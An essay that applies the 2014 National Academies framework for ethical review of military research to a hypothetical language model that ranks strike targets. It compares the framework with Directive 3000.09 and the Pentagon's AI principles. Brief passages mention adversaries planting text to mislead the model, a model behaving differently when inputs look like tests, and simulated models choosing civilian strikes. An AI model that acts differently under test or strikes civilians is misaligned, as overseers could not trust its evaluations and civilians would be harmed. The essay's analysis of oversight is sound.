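# The 2014 National Academies framework for the ethics of military technology as a model for reviewing military AI

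## Why DARPA asked for the report and what it covers

The National Academies' *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) is a guide for agencies that fund military research. It lists questions for finding the ethical, legal and societal issues a project may raise, and gives a procedure for asking them before and during the work. The National Academies are private, nonprofit bodies of scientists and engineers that advise the US government. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) requested the study in 2010 and paid for it.

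DARPA funds high-risk research for the US military. The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and its stated mission is "to create and prevent technological surprise". Stealth aircraft and the internet both grew out of its programs, and its 2026 budget is $4.3 billion. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers choose, fund and supervise projects, and hire companies and universities to do the research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA had about 100 program managers, most of them serving three to five years. Program managers at the National Science Foundation must put proposals before a panel of outside scientists, but those at DARPA can fund a project without that review if the agency's leadership agrees.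 As a result, very few people can notice an ethical problem before a project is funded.

ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and societal issues raised by research or by the uses of its results. Research on these issues became a funded field with the Human Genome Project. James Watson, the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying its effects on society, and in 1993 Congress required that share to be at least 5 percent. Dolan, Lee and Cho recount this history in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (2022). The National Human Genome Research Institute still funds this work, and its *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) sets out the next round of grants.

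The National Academies committee used "ethical" for matters of principle (what people regard as right) and "societal" for matters of interest (what people regard as desirable). It treated law as the usual starting point for both, but as insufficient, because lawmakers often act only after a controversy has begun and the laws they write leave much open to interpretation. For instance, if a rule forbids exposing research subjects to "significant" danger, someone must still decide how much danger is significant.

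### Two projects that Congress and the public rejected

DARPA had already run into trouble over such issues with Total Information Awareness, a program it began after the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program aimed to identify foreign terrorists and decipher their plans by building a large database and mining it for intelligence. The data included financial, travel, educational, medical and criminal records, many of them about Americans and many held in separate government databases.

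Civil liberties groups objected to the program's purpose as much as to its details. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called its mission "far outside what most Americans would consider acceptable". The conservative columnist William Safire also opposed the program, calling it a "super-snoop's dream" (quoted in ACLU, 2003). Early in 2003 Congress passed a measure by Senator Ron Wyden that barred the program's use against Americans and stopped further work unless DARPA explained, within 90 days, how well the system was likely to perform and how it would affect privacy.

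DARPA answered in May with its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). The agency had renamed the program because the old name, in words quoted by The Washington Times (2003), had given some people the impression that the system was for "developing dossiers on U.S. citizens". DARPA also acknowledged a more substantive concern, that the tools might work well enough to tempt agencies to collect and use more information. Congress still cut off the program's funding in September 2003, but made an exception for analysis tools used in foreign counterterrorism intelligence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that this part of the work would continue under a classified budget with little public accountability.

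DARPA started the Policy Analysis Market in 2001 as a forecasting experiment. Participants would bet on events such as a regime change in the Middle East or a terrorist attack, and the price of each bet would show how likely the traders as a group thought the event was. A similar market at the University of Iowa had predicted US elections more accurately than polls or pundits. DARPA planned to open the market in July 2003. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", and Senator Hillary Clinton called it "a market in death and destruction". Critics also objected that terrorists could bet on an attack, carry it out and collect the winnings. The Pentagon cancelled the project within a day of its public announcement.

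The National Academies committee suggested that DARPA might have foreseen both controversies if it had first consulted a wide range of people. This is easy to believe of the Policy Analysis Market, because outsiders thought of the objection almost at once. The committee acknowledged that any incentive the market gave terrorists may have been minimal, and it regretted that a promising method went largely unexplored. Total Information Awareness is a weaker example because its critics rejected the mission itself. Early consultation might only have started the same dispute sooner, although that too would have saved money.

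The National Academies committee concluded from the betting market in particular that good science does not protect a project that the public finds unethical. It presented this as a lesson about "sustainable policy", meaning policy that can keep its support over the long run. It argued that even an agency that cared only about its own future would have to think about the ethics of its work.

### The request and the committee

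In 2010 DARPA asked for a framework that policy makers, institutions and individual researchers could use to think through these issues. The National Academies committee wrote in its preface that the privacy troubles of DARPA programs in the previous decade were part of the motive. The committee doesn't name the programs, but Total Information Awareness clearly fits. DARPA later described that program as being at "the leading edge of the tension" between new security technology and civil liberties. It also set up an independent panel of privacy experts, which met with the agency in February 2011. The request for the framework went well beyond privacy. It also covered research, an earlier stage of work that the Defense Department's legal review of weapons under the law of armed conflict does not cover.

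The committee had 18 members and two co-chairs: William Ballhaus, retired from The Aerospace Corporation, and Jean-Lou Chameau of the California Institute of Technology. Herbert Lin, a staff scientist at the National Academies, directed the study and edited the published volume with the co-chairs, but he was not a committee member. The members' expertise included military operations, weapons buying, bioethics, human rights and the psychology of risk. The committee met six times, starting in August 2011, and released a prepublication version of the report in December 2013 and the final text in 2014.

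DARPA paid for the study, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. The committee anticipated a version of this concern, that special ethics procedures for the military would bury the hard questions under "a veneer of concern". It rejected the charge and credited DARPA with raising the subject. It also passed no judgment on any project in DARPA's portfolio, which kept the study general and spared the sponsor an assessment of its current work.

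### Emerging and readily available technology

The committee considered only what it called emerging and readily available (ERA) technologies. These are new, and they cost so little compared with traditional military technologies such as nuclear weapons that less advanced nations, non-state groups and even individuals can obtain them. DARPA had called them "democratized technologies", but the committee dropped that term because it was easy to misunderstand.

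Unlike nuclear weapons, ERA technologies can be made without large engineered systems, and no government controls a chokepoint for the materials or knowledge they require. Some are cheap from the start. Others, especially software, are cheap to apply because commercial firms have already paid for the expensive part. Any military lead the United States gains from ERA technologies is therefore likely to be short.

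Ethical review of such technologies is harder because it depends heavily on guessing how people will use them. Forecasters do this badly even with ordinary inventions. The planners of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, expected people to use it mainly to run programs on distant computers. Soldiers also improvise. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces used bulldozers to bury Iraqi troops in their trenches. Low cost makes prediction harder still, because each additional group with access may find another use, and a review done in advance is unlikely to anticipate them all. The users also live in many countries and cultures, so a handful of officials with similar backgrounds may fail to see what others will find objectionable.

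Development is also uncertain. A forecaster has to guess whether the science is sound, whether it can be turned into a working product, what the product will cost and whether it will beat existing alternatives, and the errors compound. There is little time to correct them. The National Academies committee observed that significant advances in these fields can come within months, while law and policy change far more slowly. In software, a research project may produce something already close to a usable tool.

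The committee chose seven fields as illustrations. It called three of them foundational technologies, because they make progress possible in many areas at once:

- information technology
- synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms
- neuroscience

It called the other four application domains, because each answers to a particular set of military problems:

- robotics and autonomous systems
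- prosthetics and human enhancement
- cyber weapons
- nonlethal weapons

The report has no separate entry for artificial intelligence but covers it under information technology, which the committee described as the basis of both autonomous systems and cyber weapons. Whether a particular AI system is cheap enough to count as an ERA technology may not matter much in practice. Several reviewers of the draft thought the framework applied to nearly all military research. The committee did not make that claim because it had studied only ERA technologies, but it said it would welcome the wider use.

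### Premises and scope

The framework rests on the assumptions that defending the nation against external threats is a morally sound goal and that people who work in military research want to behave ethically. These assumptions explain the report's tone, since the committee set out to help well-meaning program managers do their jobs and had little interest in policing them.

The committee's own history of the subject gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. From the late 1940s the Central Intelligence Agency ran drug experiments on people, some of whom did not know they were subjects, and a 1977 Senate report attributed two deaths to the program. Officials first justified it as a defense against Soviet and Chinese interrogation methods, but the Senate found that this purpose "soon became secondary" to learning how to control people's minds. Even if most of those involved meant well,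 the program suggests that fear of a rival can override good intentions.

The first assumption, that developing weapons can be ethical, limits whose views are fully considered. The committee wanted diverse views, but it also advised agencies to keep control over how they take input from people who will not accept that assumption. The committee also took for granted the US policy of seeking technological superiority, but noted a drawback. Expecting to face a weapon has historically made people think about its ethics, and that pressure is weaker in a country confident of its lead.

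Within these limits the committee examined three areas of concern.

The conduct of research covers choosing a topic, designing experiments and carrying them out. Here the committee looked mainly at people who are affected by research but are not formal subjects, such as those living near a test site, because other rules already protect formal subjects.

The applications of research raise questions about both intended effects and side effects. Any objection to a laser built to blind soldiers would concern its intended effect. Few people would object to the purpose of a vaccine against a biological weapon, but severe reactions among the troops who receive it would raise concerns. The committee also included civilian uses of military technology in this category, such as police surveillance with drones.

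Unforeseen consequences arise when an experiment escapes control or when someone finds a use that the developers never imagined. The committee admitted that anticipating the unanticipated is a contradiction in terms. But it argued that agencies that have worked through many foreseeable problems will respond faster to unforeseen ones, provided they keep monitoring a project after it begins.

The committee left out decisions about actual operations, such as rules of engagement and command arrangements, because it held that nobody can know them at the research stage. It also left open how to choose between conflicting ethical views, a process it regarded as political.

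### How military research differs from civilian research

Most earlier work on ELSI concerned civilian science, and the National Academies committee thought the military could not simply copy it. The clearest difference is that military research may be intended to cause harm. "Avoid harm" can serve as a rule for civilian researchers, who do not ordinarily set out to injure people or destroy property, but a weapons designer cannot follow it. The committee therefore replaced it with a duty to avoid *unnecessary* harm, to the enemy as well as to bystanders. This standard is much harder to apply, because someone has to judge what a military purpose requires, and the law of armed conflict accepts that some civilians will die in lawful attacks.

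New weapons also change what counts as harm. A cyber attack might ruin a country's economy without killing anyone. Distance from a munitions factory was once a fair measure of a civilian's danger, but it is little help in judging exposure to a cyber attack.

Urgency is another difference. During the 1991 Gulf War, US commanders found that they had no bomb able to reach deeply buried Iraqi bunkers. Two companies produced one, which was used in combat 17 days after development began. A deliberate ethical review is hard to fit into such a schedule. The committee replied that such emergencies mostly involve specific applications and rarely basic research, and that reviewers can often work alongside engineers without delaying them.

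Some military research is secret, so fewer people can object to it. The National Academies committee held that secret projects should still be reviewed. It argued that people can often discuss a project's ethics without discussing its classified details, and that an agency can bring in reviewers who hold security clearances but have no stake in the work. Both points are sensible, but cleared reviewers are still a narrow group, and it was outsiders who stopped Total Information Awareness and the Policy Analysis Market. The committee conceded that methods built for open civilian research are likely to work less well on classified projects.

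## The questions the framework asks, applied to a military AI project

"An Analytical Framework for Identifying Ethical, Legal, and Societal Issues," the fifth chapter of the National Academies' 2014 report, lists questions for program managers to ask about a research project. Some address each group of people the project might help or harm. The rest cover themes that tend to come up for several groups.

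### Groups and themes

The committee called the groups stakeholders, although it conceded that the word fits adversaries poorly because a state does not seek their agreement to a weapon. It included adversaries because the law of armed conflict requires states to consider their interests. It defined noncombatants broadly, to include aid workers, soldiers' families and future generations as well as bystanders. The framework has several questions for each group. The table gives one question per group that matters for AI, in shortened form.

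| Group | Sample question |
|---|---|
| People connected with the research | Who speaks for those who are affected but cannot give consent? |
| Users | What will long-term use do to the people who operate the system? |
| Adversaries | How soon could an enemy build the same thing, and how would it use it if it ignored the law? |
| Nonmilitary users | What new issues would arise if the police adopted it? |
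| Organizations | Will it change who is accountable, or discourage junior staff from objecting? |
| Noncombatants | How could it affect civilians on and off the battlefield? |
| Other nations | Would allies still be willing to fight alongside a country that uses it? |

The themes have questions of their own:

| Theme | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Scale | Does wider use change the ethical calculation? |
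| Humanity | Does it give machines too much control over combat? |
| Technological imperfections | Who decides how safe it must be, and on what basis? |
| Unanticipated military uses | What could soldiers do with it beyond the official plan? |
| Civilian use | What safeguards should come before a civilian version? |
| Changing ethical standards | How well must it do a job that people used to do? |
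| Secrecy | How can anyone review the ethics of classified work? |
| Opportunity costs | Why fund this and not another project with similar costs and prospects? |

Many of the questions will be irrelevant to any given project. The committee accepted this, but wanted managers to have a defensible reason for each question they skip. It tried to shorten the list and found that a shorter one would suit fewer technologies.

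The committee also gave three signs that a technology is likely to raise serious issues:

- It is useful in many fields.
- It could harm people on a very large scale, whether or not anyone intends this.
- It challenges traditional, often religious, ideas about life and humanity.

One sign is enough to justify special attention, and more than one justifies more. Genetic engineering shows all three to some degree. A large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language) arguably does too when an army uses it to help choose whom to kill. But every general-purpose AI model is useful in many fields, and the army might use the same one to schedule truck repairs and to pick targets. The signs are therefore little help to a manager deciding which of several AI projects to worry about.

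In *Sources of ELSI Insight*, the chapter before the framework, the National Academies committee (2014) observed that a plan for using a technology can raise ethical problems even when the technology itself does not. Its example is a system that can fire by itself, fire under human control or only identify targets. A plan for using this system would be suspect if it did not properly specify when soldiers may let it fire by itself.

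### What the committee said about autonomous systems

The robotics section of the National Academies' *Application Domains* (2014) is the part of the report closest to today's military AI. It begins with the ethical case for autonomous systems. Machines can take over dangerous work, so fewer soldiers die. A drone can circle near a target for much longer than a pilot safely could, which gives its operator more time to work out who else an attack might hurt. An operator who is in no danger also will not fire out of fear.

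The advantages of patience and calm come from remote control, where a person watches the target and decides whether to attack. They do not automatically carry over to an autonomous weapon system, which the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

The first problem the committee raised was responsibility. The law of armed conflict relies heavily on holding individuals responsible, and nobody can punish a machine. The people who might answer for it instead include the operator, the commanders who ordered its use and the programmers. Military organizations presume that whoever decided to use a weapon is responsible for the result. But that person may escape blame if the weapon had a flaw they could not have known about.

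This excuse becomes more plausible as software becomes harder to understand. The committee thought most complex systems are already beyond any one person's understanding. Different people write different parts, the whole is too large to follow in detail, and the program may combine its inputs in ways nobody could have anticipated. Even testing that reveals some flaws cannot prove there are no others. Language models are harder still to understand because their behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from written rules an inspector could read.

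The committee also asked whether a machine can distinguish a lawful target from a civilian, and whether it can judge when the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. Judging whether harm is excessive is probably harder to automate, because it means weighing lives against the target's military value, which a camera can't detect.

Some analysts argue that autonomous weapons make war more likely, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will be quicker to fight, and war would no longer be a last resort. The committee reported this argument without endorsing it. The argument applies to any weapon that keeps its users out of danger, including a long-range missile, so it is not specific to autonomy.

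### The drug that keeps soldiers awake

The National Academies committee used a hypothetical case about a research director at a Defense Department science agency to show how the questions might work in practice. A respected researcher offers her a drug that he believes can keep people awake and working for seven days and nights. His data show no harmful effects after people stop taking it. The military wants a way to help small units hold out where reinforcements cannot reach them.

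Working through these questions, the director would want to know which harmful effects the researcher looked for, and at what doses. Soldiers in a trial may not be free to refuse, since their superiors can give them orders. If the drug works, commanders might keep troops in battle longer, and civilian workers might feel pressure to take it too.

She could turn the researcher down, simply invite a full proposal, pay for research on the drug's social effects, or fund a limited trial while continuing to monitor the people who have already taken it. The committee considered the list's most important feature to be that it contained "more than two options", so she does not have to choose between ignoring the ethical issues and rejecting the researcher.

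The committee left out the theme of unanticipated military uses here, to illustrate that not every theme applies to every project. This was an odd choice, because an interrogator could use the drug to deprive prisoners of sleep, and the same chapter noted that soldiers might use nonlethal weapons for torture. Even the committee that wrote the questions could miss an issue by deciding too early that a question did not apply.

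### An invented case: a model that ranks targets

In another invented case, a program manager receives a proposal to adapt a commercial language model to read surveillance reports and rank the possible targets they describe. An officer would look at the ranking and approve or reject each strike. This would be a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes.

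The proposal is realistic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several US defense projects of this kind, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that the company Scale AI adapted for planning and for analyzing adversaries.

The committee's questions about users concern a system's effects on the people who operate it, such as strain from long hours at a keyboard or stress from work they find morally wrong. With a target-ranking system, the larger worry is the effect on the officer's judgment, because the approval step protects civilians only if officers reject bad recommendations. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

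Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) measured this kind of reliance in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same exercise in 2022. Participants saw ten aircraft, each for ten seconds or less, and decided whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

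When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These figures, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and experience with AI, come from the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to show the AI's mistake. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

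The result is encouraging, but it may understate the problem. The percentages appear to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to abandon. Kahn and colleagues also could not test whether people overlook what an AI fails to mention. This matters a great deal for a ranking, because an officer may never see the report that a building has become a school.

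An older experiment had a much worse result. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to identify enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission, and had a robot agree or disagree with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. One likely reason is that the symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian had appeared for less than a second, so participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory. The manager might therefore insist that officers see the original reports beside the ranking, and have time to read them.

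Officers may have little time to review each target. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using AI software called the Maven Smart System, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If each officer has to approve far more targets, approval may become a formality, even though the officer remains responsible for the result.

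The questions about organizations raise this problem directly. They would also prompt the manager to consider a junior analyst who doubts a high-ranked target and must now challenge a ranking based on every report. The manager could require the system to record what evidence the officer opened before approving a strike, and could have the military decide in advance who is responsible for a flaw in the model.

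The manager must also decide how good the system has to be. The National Academies committee asked whether a machine need only do better than the average person or should be nearly perfect. It expected critics to blame a machine's autonomy for any mistake, however good its record. Even the weaker standard is hard to define here, because a system can have a lower error rate than people and still make more mistakes if it proposes more targets. Suppose human analysts propose 20 targets a day and 5 percent are wrong, which is one mistake a day. A system that proposes 200 a day with only 2 percent wrong makes four mistakes, which puts more civilians in danger unless officers catch the extra errors.

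The choice of supplier also affects the standard. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which off-the-shelf models made each country's decisions. All three models he tested chose to strike civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 an average of 0.9 times. Newer models have replaced these, and ranking targets for an officer is a different job from running a war, so the results do not predict how the manager's system would behave. But a nearly fourfold difference on the same test is a good reason to compare several models before choosing one.

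Evidence from actual operations would be better, and some of it is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, which in fact increased. This does not prove that the AI caused the increase, since other things about the campaign may have changed too. Still, the manager should not assume that such a system will protect civilians.

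Officers might also use the system in ways the proposal does not mention, as US troops found an unplanned use for bulldozers in the Gulf War. The officers could use it to rank individual people instead of buildings, or approve the top ten targets as a batch when time is short.

Official uses can also widen. In September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief said the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The same month, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000. Reviewing a tool for a few targeting teams would reveal little about a system on that scale.

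The questions about adversaries also raise the problem of countermeasures. An enemy who learned that a language model was reading the reports could plant false information, or text written to mislead the model.

Secrecy would limit who could check any of this. The National Academies committee observed that basic research is usually open, but that work is more likely to become classified as it approaches a specific military use. The ethical issues often first become visible at that same stage. The surveillance reports would probably be secret from the start. Besides using cleared reviewers, the manager could ask outside researchers to test the model on made-up reports.

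Like the director in the drug example, the manager has choices besides yes and no. For example, the manager could first fund work on using the same model for a different task, finding signs of civilians near targets that human analysts have already chosen.

### What the questions miss

The committee's questions about commerce concern companies that adapt military technology for civilian customers. In the target-ranking case, civilian technology is adapted for military use, and the supplier is not one of the seven groups. But the supplier decides what the model learns from, what to disclose about its training and what customers may do with the product. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have dropped bans on military use from their policies. A supplier could also restore such a ban, perhaps during a war, so the manager would need to know who holds a copy of the model and whether the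 supplier can alter or withdraw it.

The committee partly foresaw the problem of changes after delivery. It observed in its chapter on sources of insight that many small improvements can make an earlier ethical judgment obsolete, and it wanted managers to return to the questions throughout a program's life. But it was thinking of improvement over many years. A supplier may replace a language model within months, and the new version may rank the same reports differently even though its purpose has not changed. None of the listed questions covers which changes should require new tests.

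Test results may also be misleading. The committee treated testing as incomplete because a system will meet situations that nobody tested. A language model might behave differently when its input looks like a test, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. To detect it, the manager would have to compare the test results with records of the system's rankings in real operations, and a research agency may never receive those records.

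A careful manager might consider suppliers, updates and testing under the heading of technological imperfections. It would also be easy to add a few questions about them, since the committee never claimed that its list was complete and expected the questions to change over time.

### No method for settling disagreements

Suppose the review establishes that the target-ranking system would save the lives of some US soldiers but kill some additional civilians. The manager then has to decide which matters more, and the framework provides no method for doing so, as the National Academies committee acknowledged. The committee suggested comparing possible actions by their foreseeable consequences, the duties and rights involved, who is responsible for what, and whether each action is fair to everyone affected. But it gave these considerations no weights and did not think a formula could combine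 them.

The committee argued in its defense that priorities vary with the circumstances, and that the discussion is worth having even if people reach different answers. Discussion can show that some positions are better grounded than others, and searching broadly for problems at the start makes later surprises less likely. In the National Academies' *Going Beyond Initial A Priori Analysis* (2014), the chapter on the limits of prediction, the committee added that many of these dilemmas have no technical solution and that a search for consensus may never end.

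The committee had good reason not to offer a formula, since no fixed exchange rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives would command wide agreement. But it could have asked for something more modest, such as having managers write down, before they see the test results, how many errors they would accept. Otherwise a manager who already wants the project can work through every question and still find reasons to continue. The committee did say that managers should consider the questions before making a judgment, but a list of questions cannot make them follow that order.

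## How the proposed review works and how it differs from existing military reviews

In the last chapter of its report, the National Academies committee made five recommendations, four to agencies that fund military research and one to the universities and companies that carry it out. In an agency that followed them, people besides the program manager would look at every project, and would look again after the work began.

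### The five recommendations

The committee wanted an agency's senior leaders to state publicly that they care about ethical, legal, and societal issues, to repeat this from time to time, and to name someone accountable for addressing those issues. It thought little would happen without the leaders' support, but that if leaders only made declarations, staff would voice agreement without acting on it.

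This accountable office is modeled on a practice in businesses where one undetected mistake can kill people or cause huge financial losses. There, a safety or quality engineer on a project reports both to the project manager and to the head of a separate engineering or quality department. Both supervisors must agree to the appointment and either can end it, so people call the arrangement "two to hire, one to fire". The engineer helps the project meet its budget and schedule, but must alert the department if the team uses questionable practices.

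On a DARPA program, someone with the same double duty could take an ethical concern past a program manager who did not want to hear it. The committee offered this as one option among many. Its weakness is that a manager who dislikes a warning might remove the person who gave it.

The second recommendation contains the review itself, which has five processes:

- screening, a quick check of every proposed project
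- assessment, a closer look at the projects that screening flags
- monitoring, repeated checks while the work runs
- engagement with the public, as needed
- periodic review of the process itself

The committee expected public engagement to reveal concerns an agency had overlooked and to weaken later complaints that the agency had ignored someone. Engagement does not require the agency to reach agreement with anyone. The committee also had a practical reason for consulting future users. Commanders can order US troops to use a system that the troops find objectionable, but they can't order allies to use it.

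The other three recommendations concern expertise. Program managers generally have no training in ethical, legal, and societal issues (ELSI), although those with military experience know something about the laws of war. The committee wanted agencies to train program managers in ELSI and to keep records of past cases. Such records matter at DARPA because its managers stay for only a short time.

The committee also recommended that agencies consult outside experts, who risk less than employees do by being frank. It acknowledged that advisers who hope to be hired again have some reason to soften their criticism. It also recommended that universities and companies help their researchers with ethical, legal, and societal issues (ELSI), much as they already help with contracts and legal questions.

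### The path of a proposal

The committee gave one example of how an agency might run the first three processes. Every funding applicant answers a question about the ethical, legal and societal issues their research might raise. An agency employee then screens all the proposals, including classified ones, using those answers as a starting point. The committee thought this would rarely if ever be a full-time job. The screener either releases a proposal to the ordinary funding process or sends it to an assessment committee.

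The assessment committee consists of agency staff, who can call in colleagues or outside experts. It asks how likely the issues are to arise, how serious they would be and whether anything could reduce them. It can then:

- decide that no action is necessary
- recommend changes to the research
- recommend against funding it
- refer it to more senior officials

The assessment committee can therefore clear a project by itself but cannot stop one. It might recommend funding the target-ranking proposal on the condition that officers see the original reports beside the ranking.

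The agency might review each funded project every year. The assessment committee would look again at projects that had raised significant issues, and the screener at the rest. Researchers could also report new concerns as they noticed them.

The National Academies committee let each agency choose whether to assess research before, during or after the funding decision, provided the assessment could still change the research. Earlier assessment seems better, since a manager who has already promised the money has a reason to defend the project.

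The committee also wanted the process to be as light as possible. It had seen large organizations turn good policies into "bureaucratic checklists and mindless procedures". It thought the work would get easier as an agency gained experience with similar projects.

### Why one check is not enough

A light screening will miss things. Suppose an agency receives 200 proposals, of which 20 raise real concerns, and its screener does fairly well. These numbers are invented:

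| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real concern | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No real concern | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The agency sends 32 proposals to assessment, and more than half are false alarms. These waste some time, but the assessment committee can correct them. The 6 missed proposals are worse, because nobody looks at them again unless the agency monitors its projects.

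If a second check also catches 70 percent of real concerns, and its mistakes are independent of the first screener's, it will find about 4 of the 6 missed concerns and leave about 2. It may also raise around 16 false alarms among the 162 harmless projects. But if the same person repeats the check and makes the same mistakes, all 6 concerns will still be missed.

The National Academies committee suggested mixing reviewers who know a project with reviewers who are new to it, though real reviewers will usually fall somewhere in between. Those who know the project save time, and newcomers may notice something different, but at least two people must then look at every project. A newcomer with the same training and background as the first reviewer may still share that person's blind spots, which is another reason to use outsiders.

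Monitoring can also find problems that did not exist at the start, as when a model built to schedule repairs is later used to choose targets. The committee wanted monitoring to catch what screening had missed, but it also told reviewers to look for new issues and not to reopen the debate over the original project. These aims are in tension, because a reviewer who looks only for what has changed will miss concerns that were there from the beginning.

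The review of the process itself might have helped, but the committee meant it mainly to check that the rules were not overburdening people. An agency could learn more by having a new team screen a random sample of the 168 cleared proposals, since it would not otherwise know whether it had missed 6 concerns or 16.

### Three existing military reviews

#### Legal weapons review

Lawyers check the weapons that the Defense Department acquires against the law of armed conflict. According to the National Academies committee's chapter on review mechanisms, they do this early in the buying process and consider a weapon's normal or expected use. They do not have to foresee every possible misuse, and they do not review research and development. They would probably never review a drug that keeps soldiers awake, since it is not a weapon.

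#### Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The Defense Department introduced this requirement in a November 2012 directive meant to reduce the chance of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The department later replaced that directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions require one review before formal development and another before fielding, according to Michael Horowitz, an official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023).

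Under the 2023 version, three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. They check, among other things, that:

- the weapon leaves its users and their commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" about attacks
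- the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets
- realistic testing is planned or, before fielding, complete
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon

If the officials refuse approval, the military may not develop or field the technology. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The most important are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Others include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles.

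The 2023 revision made modest changes. It clarified which weapons need senior review, added the Department of Defense's AI principles and set up a working group to support the reviewers. An official quoted by the department called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) largely agreed, but criticized the lack of major change because loopholes such as the waiver remained.

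These reviews start much later than the one the National Academies committee proposed. Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. By the time of the first senior review, an agency like DARPA may have finished its part. The working group is also limited to government employees and serving military personnel.

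The directive is stricter in one respect, because it requires new approval if a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. This partly answers a question the committee's list omits, which is what changes to a system should require another review.

The effect of the senior reviews is hard to judge. A department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one, according to a statement cited by Human Rights Watch. After the revision, DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the department how it was carrying out the new reviews, and the department did not answer. Perhaps few weapons qualified for review, or developers kept their designs within the exemptions.

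#### The AI principles

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate care and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit it.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses and undergoes testing for them.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

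The department then issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway to put the principles into practice. The Department of the Air Force describes the pathway as covering governance, the workforce and the management of systems throughout their lives. The principles contain no approval step. They have had the most effect through Directive 3000.09, which requires senior reviewers to check that an autonomous weapon is consistent with them.

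| | Committee's proposal | Legal weapons review | Senior review under 3000.09 | 2020 AI principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any research project | Acquiring or modifying a weapon | A new or substantially changed autonomous weapon, unless exempt | Any AI the department develops or uses |
| Stage | Around the funding decision, then regularly | Early in acquisition | Before formal development and before fielding | Throughout a system's life |
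| Who decides | Agency staff and leaders, with outside advice | Government lawyers | Three senior officials | Officials responsible for the system |
| Question | What ethical, legal and societal issues could arise? | Is the normal or expected use lawful? | Is there enough human judgment, testing and protection against failure? | Does the AI meet the five principles? |
| Power to stop a project | Reviewers can recommend against funding | The military may not support an unlawful weapon | Refusal blocks it, unless the deputy secretary waives review | None of their own |

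### What is in force in late 2026

In a January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The senior reviews are department policy rather than statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. The 2023 directive gave that power only to the deputy secretary.

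The memo neither mentions nor rescinds the 2020 principles, but Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it redefines "responsible AI" as avoiding models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The principle of equity, which concerns unintended bias, seems most at risk.

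Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to remove, which goes a little beyond the memo's text. The memo does list testing and certification as blockers, however, and a review has little evidence to assess without good test results.

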